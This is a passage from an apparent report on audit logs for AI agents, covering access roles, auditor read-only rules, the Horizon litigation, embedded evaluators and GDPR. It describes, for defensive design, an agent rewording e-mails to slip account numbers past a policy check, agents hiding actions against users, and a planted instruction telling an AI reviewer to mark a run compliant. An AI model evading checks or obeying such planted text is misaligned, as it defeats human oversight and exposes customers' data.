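| Grant access | No | No | No | Read access only, jointly | No | No |

Stopping the agent from reading its own log guards against two risks. The log contains text from other tasks, so a planted instruction that the gateway recorded last week could reach the agent again. The agent could also learn from the log which of its actions go unrecorded. If it needs to remember earlier work, the runtime can give it a separate history.

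The storage system has to enforce these limits because the company can't rely on telling the agent to leave the log alone. Pirch and colleagues explain that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it.

The capture service can append entries but can't read them, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can't use this permission to read old customer data. The intruder could still add false entries, which is why the company needs another capture point to check the entries against.

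The system administrator can usually repair machines using ordinary performance data, without reading the audit trail. He still has to install new versions of the gateway, which gives him influence over what it records. Requiring a second person to approve those changes is a compromise, because someone has to maintain the gateway.

The custodian checks the number of entries, the disk space and the fingerprints to confirm that the store is working, and can do this without reading e-mails. The custodian can extend a retention period alone because this preserves evidence, whereas shortening it can destroy evidence. Extensions still need a limit because they keep personal data for longer. The custodian can't give himself or herself access, and the storage software records each grant where the custodian can't edit it.

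The holder of the signing key has none of the custodian's powers, because a custodian with the key could rewrite the log and sign the new version. When the two roles are separate, the custodian can't produce valid signatures and the key holder can't write to the store.

The auditor can export records directly, because a custodian who supplied every copy could delay requests, charge for them or leave records out. The auditor can also block deletion during an investigation, but can't shorten the retention period afterwards.

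The agent and the capture service are software, but a small firm may not have enough staff to give each of the other four roles to a different person. It can use the test to decide which to combine. The person who reads the log could also hold the signing key, as long as they can't write to the store. The firm should not let the administrator of the agent's machine act as custodian, and may need to pay an outside supplier to store the log.

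### Why auditors may only read

Even an auditor, whose job is to find wrongdoing, should be unable to edit the record, partly because he could damage it by accident. If he opens the log in a spreadsheet and saves it, the spreadsheet may convert the times to another format or cut off a long identifier. His finding would then rest on evidence he had altered without noticing.

An auditor with editing rights is also easier to discredit. Suppose she finds the entry for E3 and reports that the agent retried a blocked e-mail. The company's lawyer could reply that she had the power to insert the entry herself, and she may have trouble proving that she didn't, even if she is honest. The lawyer couldn't make this argument if the storage system had never let her add entries.

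The audited party may also put pressure on the auditor. An internal auditor works for the company, and an outside firm may hope to be hired again. If neither can change E3, a manager gains nothing by asking them to "tidy up" the entry, even if they would like to help. An intruder who steals an auditor's password can't change it either.

The restriction is still needed alongside tamper-evident methods, because they may not identify the person who changed E3. An auditor under this restriction can still lie in his report, but a second auditor can compare the report with a record that the first couldn't change.

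### Corrections, notes and working copies

Auditors can correct mistakes, mark suspicious entries and sort large numbers of records without editing the original log.

Suppose the approval software's clock was an hour slow. The gateway recorded that the agent sent the e-mail (E6) at 10:50. The human approved it (E5) at 11:05, but the software recorded the approval at 10:05, so it seems to have come first. If the auditor corrected the time by overwriting it, she would destroy the original evidence, and the company could accuse her of inventing the violation.

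Instead, the company should add a superseding entry, a new entry that corrects an earlier one without replacing it. The new entry should contain the earlier entry's identifier, the corrected time, the evidence that the clock was slow, and the names of the person who asked for the correction and the person who confirmed it. The auditor can request the correction, the team that runs the approval software can confirm it, and the capture service can append it. Readers need to see both entries, because the correction may be wrong too.

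Auditors' interpretations belong in a separate file from the log of events. An auditor might write, for example, that a second draft "looks like evasion", which is a judgement. Each note should carry the identifier and hash of the log entry it refers to. If someone later changes the entry, its hash will no longer match the one in the note. The file should also keep old versions of the notes, so that an auditor can't quietly drop an early suspicion after talking with management.

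For sorting and searching, the auditor uses a working copy:

1. The software exports the relevant entries and records a hash of the exported file.
2. The auditor computes the hash of the file that arrived and checks that the two match.
3. He keeps this file untouched and makes a second copy, which he can sort, filter or translate.
4. His report gives the hash of the untouched file, the identifiers of the entries he relied on and the steps he took, so that someone else can repeat the work.

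NIST sets a similar limit in AU-7, which covers tools that summarise audit records. The tools may reorganise information for the reader but must not alter the content or time order of the original records. The same limit applies to an AI model that helps an auditor search a long log. The model should work on a copy, because the log may contain instructions that misled the agent being audited and could also mislead the model.

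### Changing the record without editing it

Even if a company lets no one edit log entries, one person could still falsify the record by changing the log settings or reports, so it makes sense that NIST included both in AU-9.

Changing the retention settings is probably the simplest way to delete a log entry. If the administrator cuts the retention period from two years to seven days, the storage software will delete E3 next week as part of its normal work. Its list of deletions will look routine because it will include everything else from that day. The company can prevent this by applying a shorter period only to future entries and by recording the change in a store that the administrator doesn't control. Write-once storage in its stricter mode also keeps the original retention date.

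Someone who plans ahead can instead change the capture settings to stop recording blocked attempts, exclude one agent, or store only the first 200 characters of each e-mail. E3 then never becomes a complete entry, yet every hash check still succeeds. The gateway should therefore record any change to its settings before the change takes effect. The company can also send harmless test e-mails that the policy check is bound to block, at times the administrator can't predict, and confirm that each attempt appears in the log.

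Someone with access to the keys can damage a record as well as forge one. If the company encrypts its entries, destroying the only decryption key makes them unreadable, even though the encrypted files remain. Replacing the public key that auditors use can make genuine signatures look false. To guard against both, the company can split a backup of the decryption key between two people and give the witnesses copies of old public keys.

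Whoever owns the storage account may be able to bypass all the permissions within it. The owner can close the account, stop paying the bill or appoint a new administrator. The account therefore needs a different owner from the agent's systems, and the two owners should not share a recovery e-mail address, or one person could reset both passwords. Pirch and colleagues note that agents like OpenClaw need their users' account credentials to act for them. If the employee who runs the agent also administers the storage account, the agent may be able to administer it too.

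Most people read a log through a search page or a report, and a change to that software can hide an entry from everyone who uses it. A filter that leaves out refused actions would show only five of the six events. The log itself would be intact, so its hashes would verify, and an auditor who then relied on the report would be misled. She should compare at least some of the report with the stored entries, using software that the company's administrators can't modify. The company should also require a second person to approve changes to the report's design.

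### The Post Office's Horizon system

The litigation over Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, involved several of these weaknesses. Horizon is not an AI system, but the Post Office used its data as evidence of what people had done. Subpostmasters ran local branches under contract and were responsible for the accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed carelessness, error or crime in the branch. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and one question was whether anyone else could have altered their accounts.

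Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that staff at Fujitsu, which operated the Horizon system, could remotely insert, edit and delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Post Office staff could insert transactions only while in the branch.

Several types of Fujitsu account had such powers. The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with the APPSUP role could do more or less anything. Everyone in Fujitsu's support centre had this role for many years, although the company's internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to. *Privileged Users*, a draft summary from the litigation, described one type of inserted transaction that appeared in the branch's log under a special user ID. But Horizon's chief architect confirmed at the trial that a transaction Fujitsu inserted could look as though the subpostmaster had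 made it.

The logs of these privileged users were poor:

| Period | What the logs recorded |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing, because no such logs existed |
| 2009 to July 2015 | When a user logged on and off, but not what the user did |
| After July 2015 | More, but too little to be useful evidence of remote access, as the experts agreed |

The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019, about one every working day. The count does not measure alterations. Fujitsu's witnesses described the work as support, but Fraser found very little detail about what it involved or why staff needed such a powerful role so often.

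Fujitsu also kept forms documenting changes to branch data. Staff completed a substantial share of them after the change, and the person who raised the form was often also supposed to monitor the change.

Horizon clearly fails the test for the years before 2009, when someone could alter an account without any privileged-user log to reveal it. For the next six years, an investigator might have learned that a Fujitsu employee was logged on when an account changed, but not whether that employee had changed it. Ernst & Young reported weak controls in 2011, and Fraser concluded that they seemed to have improved only in about 2017. He also found that Fujitsu's use of its privileged access had affected branch accounts. This could have happened without bad faith, since a well-meant repair can also introduce an error.

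Horizon had a separate audit store, which recorded the keys pressed in the branch. The Post Office argued that it couldn't be expected to "crack open" a sealed store whenever it corrected an account. Fraser agreed that this would be disproportionate for routine corrections, but not for disputes. He explained that the store was sealed to prevent changes, and that one of its main purposes was to be read. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost may have discouraged requests.

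The Post Office relied instead on reports from a management system called Credence. In October 2012, Credence indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He paid the Post Office that sum but denied the reversal, and he brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

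Ernst & Young warned in 2011 that several Credence users, some on generic accounts, could change report designs without a documented request, test or approval. Nothing in the judgment links this to the Lepton error. But a reader who had only the report couldn't have told whether an error in it came from a fault or from manipulation.

Fraser called the audit data the best evidence available, though he mentioned gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store. *Privileged Users* states that some of the people who could alter branch data "may also have access" to the audit store. When a company holds the audit store and its staff can alter the accounts, the store needs an outside check.

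The case also supports keeping corrections and notes apart from the original record. The Post Office issued more than 100,000 account corrections a year from 2006, and it fixed a mistaken correction by issuing another. About 23% of the corrections that subpostmasters disputed relating to one bank, Santander, turned out to be wrong. In some of Fujitsu's incident records, staff ruled out user error in the text but then closed the case under a misleading code, so a reader who saw only the code would have blamed the subpostmaster.

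Subpostmasters couldn't record their disagreement in Horizon. It had no button for disputing a figure, which its chief architect described as a deliberate choice, so they had to ring a helpline outside the system. In the e-mail example, an approver who denies having approved E5 should be able to attach a statement to the entry through the file of notes, which doesn't require the power to alter the entry itself.

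### Emergency access

Strict separation can delay repairs when something breaks. If the log store's disk fills up at night, an agent may stop sending e-mails because it can't record them, and the only person on call may be a system administrator with no rights over the store. NIST allows organisations to skip dual authorisation when an immediate response is necessary to protect public or environmental safety. That exception might apply if a full disk stopped the controls of a chemical plant, but it would rarely apply to a delayed e-mail.

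The company can set up an emergency account with a few temporary powers, such as adding disk space, restarting the store and cutting off a reader whose password has been stolen. The account should not be able to delete entries or shorten their retention, because an emergency hardly ever requires destroying old records. If a disk fills up, for example, staff can add another.

The administrator could still misuse the account, so he must not control the record of what he does with it. Opening the account should alert a colleague immediately, and the permission should expire after a few hours. The system should copy the full text of every command to a machine he can't reach. NIST's AU-6(8) similarly calls for full-text analysis of privileged commands on a separate system. A log that recorded only when he logged on and off, as Fujitsu's once did, would be of little use.

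Someone other than the administrator should review the session the next day. If the administrator added disk space and restarted the store, the review may take five minutes. The company should also count how often staff use the account. If they use it every working day, it has become an ordinary permission, and the company should either give someone that permission openly or find out what keeps breaking.

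### Unlawful content in the log

Sometimes a log contains material that the company has no right to keep. For example, an agent that reads incoming e-mail might copy an illegal image or a list of stolen passwords into the log. The rule against deletion then conflicts with the law, and the company can't resolve this by giving the custodian a general power to delete.

It helps to plan for deletion when designing the log. If the event record contains only a hash of the text or image, and the content itself is stored separately, the company can delete the content and keep the record. The hash chain remains valid because the software computed it from the event record, which hasn't changed. This design also makes it easier to handle people's erasure requests.

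The problem is harder if the content is inside a chained entry. Suppose the company has to remove the text of E3, e₃, but keeps its fingerprint, h₃. An auditor can still check that h₄ follows from h₃ and e₄, and so on to the end of the log, but she can no longer check that h₃ came from e₃. She needs an explanation of the removal that doesn't come only from the person who removed the text.

The custodian should first block access to the content, which stops further harm without destroying anything. A lawyer outside the team that runs the agent then decides whether the company must delete it. Even viewing or copying some material, such as images of child abuse, may be a crime, so the company may have to involve the police before anyone examines it. Two people carry out any deletion, and the software appends an entry that records their names, the time, the legal reason and the identifier of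 the affected entry.

An administrator who wanted to hide E3 could claim that the blocked e-mail contained unlawful data, and he might be right, since the policy check blocked it for a reason. The lawyer should therefore ask whether the company can remove only the account number and keep the time, the decision and the rule that blocked the e-mail. An auditor would then still know that the agent's first attempt had failed.

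## Who may read the record, and how much of it

An auditor who can't change the log may still be able to read about every customer the agent has looked up. Least-privilege read access prevents this by letting each reader see only the records and fields they need for a stated task, and only while they need them. To apply it, the company has to know what each reader is trying to find out.

### Eight readers

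Suppose the company also rents its e-mail agent to other firms, so the people who want to read its log include business customers.

| Reader | Question | Least access that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigator | Why did this e-mail go out? | Every entry for one run, with both drafts, until the case closes |
| Outside auditor | Do the company's controls work? | Times, tools and decisions for all runs, and the full text of a sample |
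| Regulator | Did the company break the law? | The same, plus whatever its legal powers allow |
| Business customer | Did the agent keep to our contract? | Entries for the customer's own runs |
| User, such as the employee at E1 | What did the agent do in my name? | Actions and results in the user's own runs |
| Person affected by a decision | What did the agent do with my data? | An explanation, and the entries about that person |
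| Researcher | How often do agents retry blocked actions? | Counts, or runs with the names removed |
| The agent | Which steps of this task are done? | Its working history, but not the log |

The internal investigator reads a lot of text, but only from one run. She has to compare the two drafts to judge the rewrite at E4, but she doesn't need the agent's other e-mails from that day. She also shouldn't use the case to check how fast the employee works.

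An outside auditor needs a little information about every run, so her access is the hardest to limit. A regulator asks questions similar to an auditor's, but its powers come from statute, so the company can't narrow them by contract. A court can also order a company to hand over logs, as one did in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT.

Business customers can see nearly everything about their own runs. The exact wording of the policy rules is an exception, because a dishonest employee could use it to phrase an e-mail that gets past the check.

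Surapani and colleagues want both users and the people whose data an agent handles to be able to contest the agent's actions afterwards. A customer whose account number was sent out by e-mail needs part of the record to do that, but the raw result of E2 might contain other customers' details. The company can send her only the entries about her, with an inclusion proof for each.

### Ways to limit reading

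The investigator can begin with metadata, which is information about an event other than its content, such as the time, the tool and the policy decision. She would see a blocked e-mail, an approval ten minutes later and a sent e-mail, which is enough to suspect a retry and ask for the two drafts.

Metadata can also reveal secrets. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warns its staff about sensitive names in calendar entries because displays outside meeting rooms may show them. It adds that confirming a lack of access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Similarly, a reader whose search returns "access denied" learns that a matching record exists. Returning an empty result would hide this, but an auditor might then conclude that nobody had approved the e-mail. She needs to know how many matching entries the system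 is withholding.

The investigator's permission should name the case, so that she can open only entries from that run. It should exclude fields she doesn't need, such as customers' dates of birth, and expire after, say, 14 days unless a second person extends it. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking an agent's permission each time it uses a tool, rather than relying on broad permission granted at the start. Checking permission at each use also suits people reading a log. If the case closes at noon, a search at 12:01 should fail even if the investigator is still logged in.

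Some readers never need to open an entry. Ojewale and colleagues describe a health system whose AI assistant drafts notes on patient visits. After delays in follow-up care, the safety team wants to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with few changes. A query the organisation wrote and approved in advance could return the percentage without displaying any notes.

Counts can still identify people. If 214 customers received an e-mail about a missed payment, and the same query without Mr Jones returns 213, the reader knows that Mr Jones missed a payment. Refusing queries about small groups wouldn't prevent this, since both groups are large. The software also has to compare each query with the reader's earlier ones, or add small random errors to the results.

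For the most sensitive text, the company can provide a physical or virtual reading room where readers can search records but can't take copies. This reduces leaks, but the company may be able to watch what an auditor searches for, and she has no copy if it later disputes what she read. She should at least be able to leave with a hash of each entry she relied on.

Secure computation could also hide the auditor's questions. It lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which the computation took just over a minute. But the demonstration used GPT-2, a small, old model, instead of a frontier model, and five rows of a biology dataset instead of a confidential test. Searching a year of logs this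 way would take far more computation.

### The log of reads

Every read should create an entry with the reader's name, the time, the case number, the search and the records it returned. Like the gateway, the software should write the entry before it acts, and it should log refused requests too. Someone who tries 30 customers' names in a row may be browsing, even if every search fails.

The log of reads is sensitive as well. If the approver at E5 could see that an investigator had opened his approval, he would have time to prepare a story. The auditors shouldn't review this log, because it mostly records their own reads, and neither should the custodian, who administers their access. A privacy officer who reports to neither could review it. She needs to see who read which entries and for what case, but not what the entries contain.

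Someone then has to check the privacy officer. The software can record her reads in the same log, and the head of audit can review those few lines. The two of them could still collude, so the final check has to come from outsiders, such as a witness who holds fingerprints of the log of reads. Customers can also ask who has opened their records. A customer might notice her ex-husband on the list, a connection that a reviewer inside the company would probably miss.

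### The dispute over scope

Unlike an auditor investigating a complaint, one looking for faults that nobody suspects can't say even roughly which records she needs. Suppose the agent has been getting account numbers past the policy check by writing them in words in 200 of the 20,000 e-mails it has sent since March, and only one recipient has complained. An auditor with access only to the run that led to the complaint would find one reworded e-mail and have little reason to ask for the others.

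A company that sets the scope of access can influence the findings. It might hand over genuine entries, but only from the weeks after it repaired the policy check. Access can also be incomplete without bad faith. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave outside investigators a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

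The argument against wide access is that it puts secrets and people at risk in order to look for faults that may not exist. Each of those 20,000 e-mails contains someone's data, and most are probably harmless.

The best-known argument for wider access is about AI models, not logs. In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and see its outputs. They can miss failures that appear only with inputs they didn't think to try, and they learn little about the causes of the failures they find. White-box access also lets auditors examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access gives them material such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper also proposes technical, physical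 and legal safeguards against leaks, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

An audit trail fits best in the outside-the-box category. The argument supports giving auditors more kinds of evidence, but not necessarily every record of each kind.

Some companies have since given evaluators more than black-box access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning traces. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to have still more access, including permission to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour.

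### Four ways to settle the scope

The auditor can draw a random sample, which doesn't require her to suspect anything. If a share p of the runs is faulty and she reads n of them, the chance that she meets at least one faulty run is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the sample is a small part of the log. With 200 faulty e-mails in 20,000, p is 1%, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. If only two e-mails were faulty, the chance would fall to about 3%. To get back to 95%, she would have to read more than three quarters of all the e-mails.

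The company gives the auditor the root of the log and the number of runs before she draws her random numbers. It then supplies the chosen runs with inclusion proofs. If the company knew her choices before it fixed the root, it could alter those 300 runs to make them look better.

The company can also commit to totals before anyone asks for records. Every evening, it could send a witness the number of runs, blocked e-mails and approvals. If it reported 15 blocked e-mails for the day of the complaint and later gives the auditor records of only 12, three are missing. If it regards the totals as trade secrets, it can send a hash of them and reveal them to the auditor later. It must add a long random number before hashing, or anyone could work out the 15 by trying small numbers. Totals don't reveal events that the gateway mislabelled or never recorded.

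If the auditor and the company can't agree on whether the auditor needs a record, a third-party arbitrator can read it and decide. Both sides should choose the arbitrator before the audit begins, and the company shouldn't be able to replace the arbitrator after a decision it dislikes. The company must also suspend deletion of the disputed records, or it could avoid disclosing them by waiting until they are deleted.

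Finally, access can widen when the auditor finds something. For example, one reworded e-mail might entitle her to read every blocked attempt by that agent in the past 90 days. This protects the privacy of people in the other records until there is a reason to read them, but it depends on her finding the first clue.

The auditor is more likely to find a first clue if she has metadata for all runs. Even with codes in place of the addresses, she could search for every blocked e-mail that the agent followed within an hour with a successful one to the same recipient. She would find all 200 without reading any, along with some innocent corrections, and could then ask for the text of 20. It seems reasonable to give every outside auditor this metadata and a random sample from the start, and to settle access to the rest through escalation and arbitration. An auditor could still miss a rare fault that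 looks normal in the metadata.

### What embedded evaluators may read

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can follow a model through training and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see.

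On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but generally aims to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

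If the company in the example ran its e-mail agent on Anthropic's model, Claude, the exclusion of customer data would presumably prevent METR's team from reading the company's prompts or the model's replies. The team could examine how Anthropic's own agents behave inside Anthropic, but someone else would have to audit the company's e-mail agent.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

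The clearest evidence about OpenAI comes from a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, before the company made its promise. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises.

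An evaluator may be allowed to read evidence but not to publish it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

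McCandlish's concern about helping rivals is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether it justifies each redaction. Under Anthropic's terms for the embedded team, METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. That puts some pressure on Anthropic, but it is a weaker check than having a third party read the passage and decide.

Wide access let METR disagree with Anthropic. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

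The companies still choose their evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argues against such commercial ties. An evaluator who fears losing a contract may ask for fewer records than the rules allow.

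### Auditors as a security risk

An auditor who works for several AI companies is a good target for thieves, because one break-in could expose all of their secrets. In *Update on Security at METR*, published in August, METR (2026) sorts the companies' data into four classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys for using those models |
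| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning traces, and keys to models without the usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents |

METR uses information barriers to restrict access to the two most sensitive classes of information, even among its own staff. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". According to Clubic, the team at Anthropic is separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

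Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In March, a researcher without sensitive access put an application online, and a bug switched off its login check. An intruder stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR's evaluations often use models heavily, so the extra activity didn't stand out. Someone reviewing a log of who has read the record could similarly miss an intruder if auditors often download thousands of entries.

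In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a tool for running read-only queries on its database. Anyone who exploited a bug in the tool could have read unpublished data, as well as some sensitive model data of the third class that METR had put in the database by mistake. An information barrier fails if someone files a record in the wrong class. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

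METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and extended its logging of database queries. It was already sending logs from most of its platforms to software that monitors for problems including unauthorised reading. The software escalates any alert that staff leave unresolved for 12 hours. This is METR's own account, though a security firm it hired confirmed its findings on the March theft.

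AI companies are discussing further precautions with evaluators. The Indian Express mentions having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer would learn what the evaluators were looking for, and staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. Barring evaluators from working at two companies is better justified, but experts are few, and it would leave fewer of them available to each company.

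### AI models that read logs

A person would need almost 28 hours to read the 10,000 records an agent produces in a day, at ten seconds each, so companies will want AI models to do much of the reading. A model that reads the whole log also needs limits, and it can make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

An instruction planted in the customer record at E2 would also reach a model that reads the log. It might tell any AI reviewer to classify the run as compliant. The company can limit the damage by giving the reviewing model no tools and no internet connection, and by accepting only a few fixed answers from it, such as "evasion", "no evasion" and "unsure". A planted instruction could still produce a wrong answer, but it couldn't make the model e-mail the log.

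If a search assistant that answers employees' questions can read the whole log, a manager who isn't allowed to open the customer records could ask it what they contain. Surapani and colleagues discuss this as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person asking doesn't have. The assistant should search with the permissions of whoever asks, and the log of reads should name that person as well as the assistant. Sending log entries to a model run by another firm is also an export and needs the same approval.

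Models may also hide misconduct. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. In October, METR recommended treating the tools used to observe AI systems as critical to security. The agent's own model shouldn't review its runs, for the same reason that the agent shouldn't be the only author of its log, and even a different model may share some of its blind spots.

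People therefore have to check the model's work, including the runs it clears. Suppose a model reviews the 20,000 e-mails, flags 250 and clears the other 19,750. The auditor reads all 250 and a random 300 of the rest. If she finds nothing wrong in the 300, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared e-mails are faulty, but that could still be almost 200 e-mails, which is as many as the agent had disguised.

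## Complete records and privacy

Limits on who may read a log don't protect the people recorded in it if someone steals the whole log. The company protects them best by not holding their data, but an auditor may need that data. Each extra field may settle a later dispute, but it also adds personal data, a trade secret or a password to a log that attackers want.

| Field | Dispute it could settle | What a thief or a curious employee would learn |
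|---|---|---|
| Database result at E2 | Did the database return more than the agent asked for? | Details of customers unconnected with the complaint |
| Text of the blocked draft at E3 | Did the second draft evade the policy check? | The account number that the check kept from leaving |
| The agent's standing instructions | Did the company tell the agent to retry? | Prompts that a competitor could copy |
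| Arguments of a login call | Whose account did the agent use? | A password that works immediately |
| Times at which the approver opened and approved the draft at E5 | Did the approver read it? | How fast the approver works |

Passwords are easy to leave out of a log, because an auditor needs to know which account the agent used but never needs the password. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists personal data and credentials in reasoning traces among common logging mistakes. Blocked drafts are much harder to handle, because a log of everything the policy check stopped is a collection of the texts that the company considered too sensitive to send.

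### Employees who work through agents

Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action an agent takes to a human. For staff who do most of their work through agents, such a trail is also a detailed record of their day. It shows when the employee at E1 started work, how she words her requests and how often she has to correct the agent. If she asks the agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, the trail also contains health information.

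If a log shows that an approver opened a draft four seconds before approving it, an auditor would reasonably doubt that the approver had read it. But a manager could use the same timestamps to rank approvers by speed, and an approver who knew this would have a reason to approve drafts faster. Monitoring can therefore weaken the human review that the record is supposed to document.

The software could instead record only whether the draft was open for at least 30 seconds, and delete the exact times after a few weeks. A later auditor could not then tell 31 seconds from five minutes, but could still spot an approval that was too quick. The company can also ban the use of the log in staff appraisals, and the log of reads would show whether managers had obeyed.

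### Minimisation, storage limits and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. Three of the principles in its Article 5 bear on logs:

- Purpose limitation: the company collects data for a specified purpose and doesn't use it for an incompatible one, such as ranking approvers.
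- Data minimisation: it processes only the data that the purpose requires.
- Storage limitation: it keeps people identifiable in the data only for as long as the purpose requires.

Article 5 also makes the company responsible for showing that it complies, which is difficult without records. The GDPR therefore doesn't forbid an audit trail, but the company has to justify each field it logs. A possible future need is a poor justification, whereas checking whether the agent sent the approved text is a specific purpose. That purpose justifies logging a fingerprint of the e-mail but not the customer's date of birth.

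Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, the UK version of the article, begins with data that the company no longer needs and consent that the person has withdrawn, if the company has no other legal basis. Ireland's privacy regulator lists the exceptions in Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The right doesn't apply where a company needs the data for:

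- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

For most companies, the relevant exceptions are for legal obligations and legal claims. The first matters because some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs. The wording reproduced by activeMind.legal limits it to obligations under EU or member state law, so a contract or an American statute wouldn't be enough. The exception for claims should let the company keep the record of the e-mail while the complaint is open. It would be hard to justify using it to keep records of every other e-mail the agent has sent because someone might sue one day.

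Consent wouldn't solve the problem, because people must be able to refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. An employee whose job requires using the agent can hardly refuse. The company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, and weigh them against the employee's.

### Records that resist deletion

Hash chains, write-once storage and blockchains are all designed to make deletion difficult. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes between the two versions in its summary, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

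The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) don't fully apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, and an ordinary hash-chained log is not a blockchain. But a hash-chained log raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and the Board thinks the guidelines' safeguards could help with any blockchain that processes personal data.

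The Board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If the designers made no provision for deletion, the company may have to delete the whole chain. In an audit trail, complying with one customer's request could then destroy the evidence about everyone else. The company also can't assume that it may keep data for as long as the chain exists.

In general, the Board advises against putting personal data on a chain. Where it's necessary, the chain should contain only a proof that the data existed, with the data stored elsewhere. The guidelines assess three ways to disguise personal data on a chain:

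- Encryption: destroying the key makes the data unreadable, unless the key has leaked or someone later breaks the encryption.
- A hash that includes a secret key or a long random value: once the company destroys the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data.
- A cryptographic commitment: this fixes a value without revealing it. With the strongest kind, what remains on the chain is useless after the company deletes the data and the secret that goes with it.

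Encrypted and hashed data still count as personal data, so the GDPR still applies to the log. The Board also warns that encryption will not last forever, which matters for a log the company plans to keep indefinitely.

The guidelines are less clear about whether destroying a key counts as erasure. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, had asked the Board to settle this. The final text says the data becomes unintelligible but doesn't plainly call this deletion. It recommends keyed hashes in one passage, and in another advises against recording encrypted or hashed data on a chain because erasure is difficult. It seems safest to keep encrypted text off the chain, delete it on request, and rely on destroying the key for copies that are hard to find, such as those in old backups.

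### Guessing what a fingerprint hides

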